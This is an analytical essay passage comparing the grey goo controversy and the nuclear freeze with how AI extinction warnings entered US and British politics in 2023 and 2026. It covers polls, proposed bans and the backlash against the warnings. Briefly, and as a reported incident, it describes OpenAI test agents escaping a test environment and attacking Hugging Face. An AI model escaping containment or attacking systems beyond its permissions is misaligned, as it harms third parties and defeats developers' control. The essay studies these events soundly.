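Three months earlier, President Bill Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme. Most of the scientists it funded were chemists, physicists and engineers who worked on very small particles and structures and had no plans to build assemblers. But they called their field nanotechnology, as Drexler did, and the public was beginning to associate that name with the end of the world. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of predatory nanomachines, strengthened the association.

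### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, became the leading critic of assemblers. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he gave two reasons why they could never work. An assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the place where it was building, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would stay attached when the machine tried to put it down.

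*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between the two men in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, assemble molecules precisely without them. Smalley accepted that ribosomes and enzymes do this, but pointed out that they work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together in the right position, without enzymes. Smalley objected that a reaction depends on the motion of many atoms at once, not just on where two molecules meet.

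As Smalley pointed out, Drexler had no working device and had not shown in practice how to control the reactions. But Drexler correctly replied that Smalley's original argument ruled out a machine nobody had proposed. Someone outside the field could not resolve their other disagreements by reading the exchange.

Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". He had read essays by schoolchildren in the Houston area, about half of whom thought that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Each man also thought that the other was endangering public support for nanotechnology.

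### How scientists drew the boundary

Smalley had a stake in how the public saw the field. He had urged Congress to fund it and had co-founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes. In December 2003, two days after the exchange's publication date, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Supporters of Drexler's ideas had hoped the law would order a study of molecular manufacturing. The final text instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used.

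The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks. Their report of July 2004 dealt with grey goo in an annex. The working group found no sign in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. It took the toxicity of nanoparticles much more seriously, and recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance and that companies avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until researchers knew more about them.

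Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to separate their field from claims they consider unscientific. Here the boundary between nanoparticle risks and grey goo was defensible, and it also suited the field. Nanoparticles existed, laboratories could test them on cells and animals, and the remedy for their risks was more research and ordinary regulation. Acknowledging those risks made the field look responsible and even brought it new grants. If Joy was right about grey goo, the remedy was to stop some of the research.

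These incentives help explain why scientists put the boundary where they did, but they don't show that it was in the wrong place. A chemist with a company to protect can still be right about the chemistry, and Drexler also had a reputation and an institute to defend.

### Whether the warning was sound

Drexler weakened the warning a few weeks before the Royal Society report appeared. "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", his 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make products, including parts for another factory, from specially prepared chemicals. Its machinery could not escape and sustain itself on materials in the environment. Someone would have to design a runaway replicator on purpose, which would be difficult and have little commercial use. Phoenix and Drexler thought the more pressing danger was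 that people would use the technology to make new weapons. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

Other calculations also made a sudden catastrophe look less likely. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how much waste heat replicators would give off as they consumed the biosphere. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be easier to detect. These estimates are reassuring only if people would notice the replicators in time and have a way to stop them.

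A grey goo accident therefore looks much less likely than *Engines of Creation* suggested. Smalley's broader claim, that assemblers are impossible, has less support. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do, and it recommended experiments. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler since. That could be because Smalley was right, or because the problem is hard and few people have had money to work on it.

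Most of the public never followed these arguments. The warning lost its standing because a Nobel laureate ridiculed it, official bodies set it aside, and its originator regretted the name. The same things could have happened to a sound warning about a machine that did not yet exist.

### Why the outcomes differed

No physicist could say that nuclear weapons were impossible, so Reagan had to concede the danger and argue about the remedy. Churches, unions and millions of voters also backed the freeze, and an elected president had reason to want their support. Grey goo had no mass movement, and whether it was a danger at all depended on chemistry, so journalists and officials asked chemists. In Hallin's terms, the freeze entered the sphere of legitimate controversy, while grey goo was there only briefly before returning to the sphere of deviance. Experts could not have excluded the grey goo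 warning so easily if many leaders of the field had endorsed it, as some leading AI researchers have endorsed warnings about AI.

After the freeze campaign was absorbed into mainstream politics, arms control became normal again, and later campaigners could cite a danger that presidents of both parties had acknowledged. The grey goo warning fared worse because it was excluded from serious debate. After 2004, a scientist who raised the subject of self-replicating machines risked being associated with science fiction such as *Prey*. Even so, the scare probably helped bring about the British inquiry and its attention to nanoparticles, a danger that Joy had barely discussed.

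But governments give up little by adopting a movement's language. In January 2022, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Within two months, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin was warning that countries that intervened would face consequences they had never seen in their history.

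## How AI extinction risk entered mainstream politics

For years, the claim that AI could kill everyone was treated about the same way as grey goo. Most scientists in the field ignored it, and politicians almost never mentioned it. It entered mainstream politics in two stages. In 2023, scientists, company executives and diplomats began to discuss it openly, and in 2026, elected politicians began to repeat it and propose laws in response.

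### Before 2023

In the 2000s, people who expected AI to threaten humanity mostly wrote for each other, on mailing lists and then on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. In 2013, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began to warn that people might lose control of the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk soon gave similar warnings.

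The idea that AI could cause human extinction had famous supporters long before it had political influence, but it had much less support among the researchers behind deep learning, the technique that was taking over the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, played down the danger at the time, and Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2016, AI safety was an acceptable research topic with workshops at major conferences, but many other researchers treated it as one more academic speciality and showed little interest in whether the danger was real.

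### The first wave, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT had given most people their first experience of a large language model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no laboratory paused.

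Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. When a Fox News reporter quoted the article at a White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed.

Warnings from inside the industry were harder to laugh at. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely. As Lichtenberg recounts, he told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but was now lowering that estimate. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed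 it.

The statement was well designed for an idea that people were nervous about endorsing. It left out the policies on which the signers disagreed, and its organisers released the names together, so nobody had to go first. In Granovetter's model, that is the step at which crowds stall. But signing required very little of the executives, and they went on building more powerful systems.

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction and was not binding. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models, and President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models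 to report their safety tests to the government.

The first wave therefore gave concern about AI extinction a voice in policy debate, along with some small gains in law and institutions that needed no vote in Congress or Parliament. It is harder to judge whether it also brought public agreement. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 people on 20 November, after Bletchley, 43 percent were. Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and the summit evidently caused no lasting rise. GPT-4 and the pause letter might have caused one, but both came out in March, before the first survey, so the 46 percent would already include it.

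In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden jump, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. But the first wave of concern had little lasting effect on voters' priorities. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, only 6 percent of American voters put AI among their top two issues.

### The turn against data centres

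AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Some data centres use as much electricity as a city. They were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers of public opinion, by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, showed Americans moving from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Later polls found that at least 71 percent of people opposed a data centre in their own area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants.

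Much of the anger was about money. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity rates. In the first quarter of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict construction, though both had welcomed the industry.

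Americans were also wary of AI in general by then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between mid-February and mid-March. Forty-two percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17 percent expected a positive one. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly.

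None of this was about extinction, since a data centre that ran only harmless software would raise electricity bills just as much. But the anger let politicians in either party attack AI companies at little risk, which had not been true in 2023.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

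### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was not a senior figure, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he had worked there for four months.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team and had not resigned, then publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

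The numbers were not new, but most people had never heard them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the outlet a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The same week, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die. His appointment showed that holding this view no longer kept someone from high office in the industry.

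Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Axios soon reported 142 million. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the 142 million views could come from far fewer people, many of whom may have scrolled past.

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said that guardrails were needed. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, wanted a special session on AI. President Donald Trump said he was not concerned.

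### The proposals to ban superintelligence

Cruz spoke generally about danger and guardrails. A few politicians went much further and proposed banning superintelligence, but they had started before Coxon resigned. On the day of Coxon's post, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for a ban and a moratorium on new data centres. The post gave these politicians a much bigger audience. It also coincided with new proposals in Britain, where a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

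On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The magazine Reason reports that it would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, presumably because a ban only on superintelligence itself would come too late. Congress has not passed the bill.

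The bill shows that a member of Congress can now propose a ban without ridicule. Lichtenberg makes the broader claim that Sanders, Cruz and the accounts that viewed Coxon's post "are telling us that the window is open". But people can view a post without supporting a policy, and Cruz did not endorse a ban. Sanders holds a safe seat in Vermont and has sponsored many bills that most senators would not back. A candidate who supported a ban and won a close race would be better evidence.

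### What the September polls asked

Three polls soon after Coxon's resignation produced large, widely quoted numbers. Public First conducted the first online for Politico among 2,064 adults, and the Express Tribune gives the breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll conducted the second. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the third, in which AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled panel. The table paraphrases the questions.

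| Poll | Question | Headline figure | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
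| Quinnipiac, same poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down? | 86% in favour | 9% opposed |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The four questions measure different things: in order, a judgement of risk, a feeling, a view on regulation and a view on speed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and his main worry about AI was losing his job. Someone like him could easily answer "too fast" without having thought about extinction.

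The headline figures also depend on which answers the pollster adds together. Politico's 63 percent falls to 37 percent without the people who saw a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls to 38 percent without those who were only somewhat concerned. Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll, but people who see a moderate risk may not be terrified.

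Small changes in wording can affect poll results more than real changes in belief. Early in 2026, 41 percent of Americans surveyed by YouGov said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That was slightly below both of the 2023 figures for AI, even though anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Naming a particular danger probably makes people take it more seriously, though concern may also have changed since 2023.

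These answers are also not carefully thought-out forecasts. In 2023, YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent thought the same of an alien invasion. Even sincere pessimism may have little effect on how people vote. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion that covered YouGov's 46 percent figure, one commenter recalled a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and said European green parties had seen no corresponding surge.

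Support for stopping AI development varies just as much with the choices offered. When Public First gave people two options, 48 percent wanted to pause because AI is already "good enough", and 31 percent wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Perhaps a third of people who choose a pause over continuing would accept a slowdown instead, though the Public First and Quinnipiac polls differ in other ways too. These results suggest that a slowdown is much closer to the centre of public opinion than the Sanders and Casar bill.

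Measuring whether opinion changed in 2026 requires asking the same question at two dates, and the polls that did this, or came close, found no dramatic change. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63 percent in Pew's February survey, 71 percent in a May survey that YouGov (2026) describes, and 64 percent in AP-NORC's. This comparison is rough because Pew also let people say they were not sure, which 16 percent did. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose substantially among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but did not rise among conservatives. Those two dates are too far apart to show how much of the rise happened in September.

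The second wave clearly gave the issue a voice, and this time elected politicians were among those speaking. It won some agreement, mostly on one side of politics, but no federal law in its first months. How high a priority the issue became is uncertain. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, whereas the June poll had made them choose.

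### Why September 2026?

People had been giving this warning for years before it spread, and there are several possible explanations for the timing. The evidence may have improved, or the people giving the warning may have been more credible. The public may have been angry enough about bills and jobs to believe anything bad about AI companies. Or Coxon's post may have started a cascade, in which people take up a claim because they see others doing so. Comparing the post with earlier warnings helps distinguish between these explanations.

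| Warning | Who gave it | After the Hugging Face break-in? | Majority against data centres? | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | A leader of safety research leaving OpenAI | No | No | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | A member of Anthropic's safeguards team, on leaving | No | Just forming | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff, some of them very senior | Yes | Yes | No comparable figure |
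| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | A researcher four months into his job at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Over 100 million |

New evidence is a plausible partial explanation. AI had become far more capable since 2023, and the Hugging Face break-in gave officials a real example of agents escaping a test. Axios describes Washington as already "rattled" by it. But most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the incident, so it can't have directly changed public opinion much. Its influence probably came through journalists, congressional staff and AI researchers. The break-in was also evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but that falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

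Credibility in the sense of seniority explains less than one might expect. Coxon was far more junior than Hinton or the most prominent signers of the July letter. But Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed what he said, weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Some people took that timing as a sign of marketing. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who distrust executives may well believe an employee who quits.

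Coxon's message was also plainer than the others. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", without the deadline that made Coxon's post so alarming. The July letter was a request for tools to pace development. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone within a few years, which anyone can understand and repeat. This fits Nate Soares's advice to state the danger bluntly, though one post is weak evidence for a general rule.

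Anger at the industry best explains why politicians responded so quickly. By September they knew that voters disliked data centres and wanted more regulation, so taking the warning seriously carried little risk. The anger doesn't explain the timing, because it was already there in July. It also doesn't fit well with the pattern of who became more worried about extinction. Opposition to data centres crosses party lines, so if it had been turning into fear of extinction, conservatives should have become more worried too.

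The remaining explanation is the cascade. By July the break-in had happened, a majority opposed data centres and far more senior people had spoken, yet the letter did not set off the alarm that a junior researcher's post later did. Lichtenberg suggests that something arbitrary, such as the timing of an algorithm or which accounts shared the post first, could have made the difference. The order of events also fits, since Hubinger, Marks and Benton spoke up after Coxon, and each confirmation gave other people a reason to look again. The weakness of this explanation is that it can be applied to whatever the others fail to explain. The plainer message could account for some of the gap, as could changes between 2024 and 2026 in how X promotes posts.

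Most likely, better evidence and an angry public made a large reaction possible, and luck and a blunt message determined which warning set it off. Later polls could test this. If concern about extinction spread mainly through a cascade, it should fall once people stop seeing others talk about it, unless new incidents keep people talking about it. If anger about data centres mattered more, concern should have risen most where companies are trying to build them.

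## The backlash against AI extinction warnings and what it undid

Opponents of AI regulation had organised against the first wave of extinction warnings well before the second wave arrived. In 2024 and 2025, they blocked or cancelled several of the measures that the first wave had inspired. In September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, President Donald Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. But many critics think the warnings are wrong, and that kind of disagreement is not backlash. What provoked the critics also doesn't settle whether they are right.

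### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction often estimate the probability, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he put it at 10 to 20 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, and no theory of AI is good enough to calculate from, so the forecasts rest on personal judgement. They also vary with how the question is worded. When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent on some versions of the question and 10 percent on another.

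High stakes alone are a weak answer to the uncertainty. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, but by the same arithmetic a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, and almost any frightening story could claim odds like that. A more convincing answer is that governments prepared for nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its probability. Independent testing of AI systems would be worth having whether the true chance of disaster is 1 percent or 20, partly because it would help people estimate that chance. A permanent ban is much harder to justify without some confidence in the estimate.

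Low estimates of the risk have no firmer basis. An essay in The Wire Science calls the risk low because there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or evade every effort to contain it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens this argument, since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, which can be explained without assuming they were hostile. But escaping one test environment falls far short of evading every effort to contain them.

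### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

The same essay discusses why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", or why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about it. One possible reason it gives is that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products already do. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies seek rules they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

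Executives have an interest in which rules governments adopt, but the record doesn't fit the theory very well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Nate Soares thought too modest, even though it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so exempted nearly all small companies. Trump's complaint was almost the opposite of Sacks's. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he questioned why chief executives would ask for regulations that could cripple their own companies. Both complaints can't be true of the same rule, because a rule that cripples the largest companies doesn't entrench them.

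Critics of regulation have interests too. Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, describes a report that Trump officials privately looked into whether Sacks could personally profit from blocking AI rules, though the fact that they looked into it does not show that he could. Someone who stands to gain from a claim may still be right about it, and this applies to Sacks as much as to Anthropic.

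### Whether they distract from present harms

Many researchers who study biased algorithms, surveillance or job losses complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The warnings of catastrophe did not reduce participants' concern about immediate harms, which remained their larger concern throughout.

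The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, calls this the first systematic data on the question. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted a result that would please people who fear extinction. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to her calling their concern "sci-fi doom", but accepts the finding and notes that any bias she had was against it.

The experiments address only part of the complaint. Although voters can worry about two things at once, ministers have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The evidence on whether extinction warnings divert these resources from everyday harms is mixed. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and the European Union's AI Act, which became law after a year of extinction warnings, deals largely with present uses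 such as hiring and policing. But in February 2025 the British government announced that its AI institute would concentrate on serious security risks and not focus on bias, which shows that work on extreme dangers can crowd out work on everyday ones, at least within one institution.

### Whether slowing down helps China

The public seems most divided over the argument that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, a rival government could get the most powerful AI first. Trump answered the warnings by saying "We're leading China in AI", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises that month's Politico poll, in which respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. Trump's voters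 were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

Whether slowing down is a good idea depends on how much safety it adds and how much of the lead it gives up. The table uses invented figures to show how these two effects combine. In each row, the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the two countries' chances, weighted by how likely each country is to build superintelligence first.

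| US policy | Chance the US is first | Chance of catastrophe if the US is first | Chance of catastrophe if China is first | Overall chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 80% | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| Slowdown that costs part of the lead | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Slowdown that costs most of the lead | 30% | 5% | 15% | 12% |

With these figures, slowing down reduces the danger only if the chance that China gets there first stays below 60 percent. Someone who also fears Chinese dominance for other reasons would set the limit lower. But if both countries slowed down and the risk from China's program also fell to 5 percent, the overall risk would be 5 percent whoever got there first. This reasoning underlies calls for a treaty and resembles Randall Forsberg's case for a nuclear freeze that would bind both superpowers. A treaty would need a way to detect cheating.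 Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would have more trouble telling what the computers inside were doing.

People can also want safety rules while taking the Chinese threat seriously. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the focus groups that supported testing and a "kill switch" also supported stronger export controls on AI chips, which would slow China's developers instead of America's.

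### The first reaction, 2024 and 2025

Advocates of AI safety suffered their first big defeat over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The industry lobbied hard against it, with help from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

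Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, which ended the requirement for developers to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. Vice President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, even though it contained little about extreme risks. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

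Opponents then tried to stop the states from acting. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the bar on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senators' opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the bar's main sponsor, voted to remove it. Many Republicans who opposed the bar wanted to keep state laws that protected children or musicians, so the vote wasn't about extinction. Trump tried again in December with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Engagious's focus groups also wanted states to be free to pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.

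Investors and executives also prepared for the next elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

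### What was lost and what was added

California passed a weaker law in place of SB 1047. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down. This supports the view of Soares's friend that a weaker version of SB 1047 might have passed, although the argument over the first bill may also have made the second look reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Bores's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

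| Measure | What happened in 2024 and 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report safety tests to the US government | Trump revoked Biden's order | Lost |
| SB 1047 in California | Newsom vetoed it | Never became law |
| International summits on AI safety | The Paris summit turned to opportunity and investment | Mostly lost |
| British and American AI safety institutes | Both governments renamed them and changed their priorities | Kept |
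| States' power to regulate AI | The Senate removed the proposed ban | Kept |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Two governors signed them | Added |

Every loss in the table needed only a decision by a president, a governor or the host of a summit. The attempt to take away the states' power needed a majority in both houses of Congress, and it failed. The institutes survived even though neither government needed a new law to close them, probably because officials found them useful for purposes that the new governments also cared about. In September 2025, for example, the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

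The United States had more binding AI safety law at the end of 2025 than in 2023, even though political leaders had become less willing to talk about the danger. Judged only by speeches and summits, the AI safety movement would have seemed to be losing badly.

### The "hoax" campaign of September 2026

The second reaction was much faster and more personal. Basu reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the surge of warnings after Coxon's resignation was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

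In a series of posts on 14 September, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy". He grouped them with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

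Five days later, Trump blamed the "Radical Left" for the whole campaign against AI and wrote that it had begun with an attack on data centres. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, compared this with a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters. Sixty-one percent opposed building data centres to power AI, as did 47 percent of the Republicans surveyed. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that data centre companies dug their own grave. Opposition to data centres is therefore not confined to the left, though the survey doesn't test Trump's claim about extinction.

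The third part of the campaign was a memo about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how charitable money and effort can do the most good. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the memo was written by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House, and that it was circulating inside the White House in the week of 21 September. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp line refers to some members' concern about the suffering of farmed animals. The memo names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

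The memo is partly true. People connected with effective altruism paid for much of the early research on AI safety, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funds such work. But she has said she doesn't identify with the term, and her brother says he isn't a member. Some Democrats also criticize the movement. One donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that its claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

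The memo's argument resembles the Reagan administration's use of real Soviet meddling to explain why millions of Americans wanted a nuclear freeze. A donor network can help explain who wrote the first papers on AI extinction, but not why Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". And if the warnings were a plan, it seems odd that Anthropic's employees said publicly, weeks before the company meant to sell shares, that the company had no way to keep superintelligence under control.

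### Who was driving it

Whether Trump's campaign counts as a backlash depends on the definition. It fits Patashnik's well, because the warnings threatened a policy that favoured AI companies, and the resistance was notable. The companies and their investors had a motive to resist, their campaign funds gave them the means, and a sympathetic president gave them an opportunity. The campaign fits Alter and Zürn's definition less well. Trump arguably used extraordinary tactics when he called a warning from the industry's own researchers a conspiracy, but he was defending the existing policy more than trying to restore an earlier one. Mansbridge and Shames would probably exclude the campaign, since Trump was not losing power to people who warn about AI, and posts and memos are attempts to persuade, even if crude ones.

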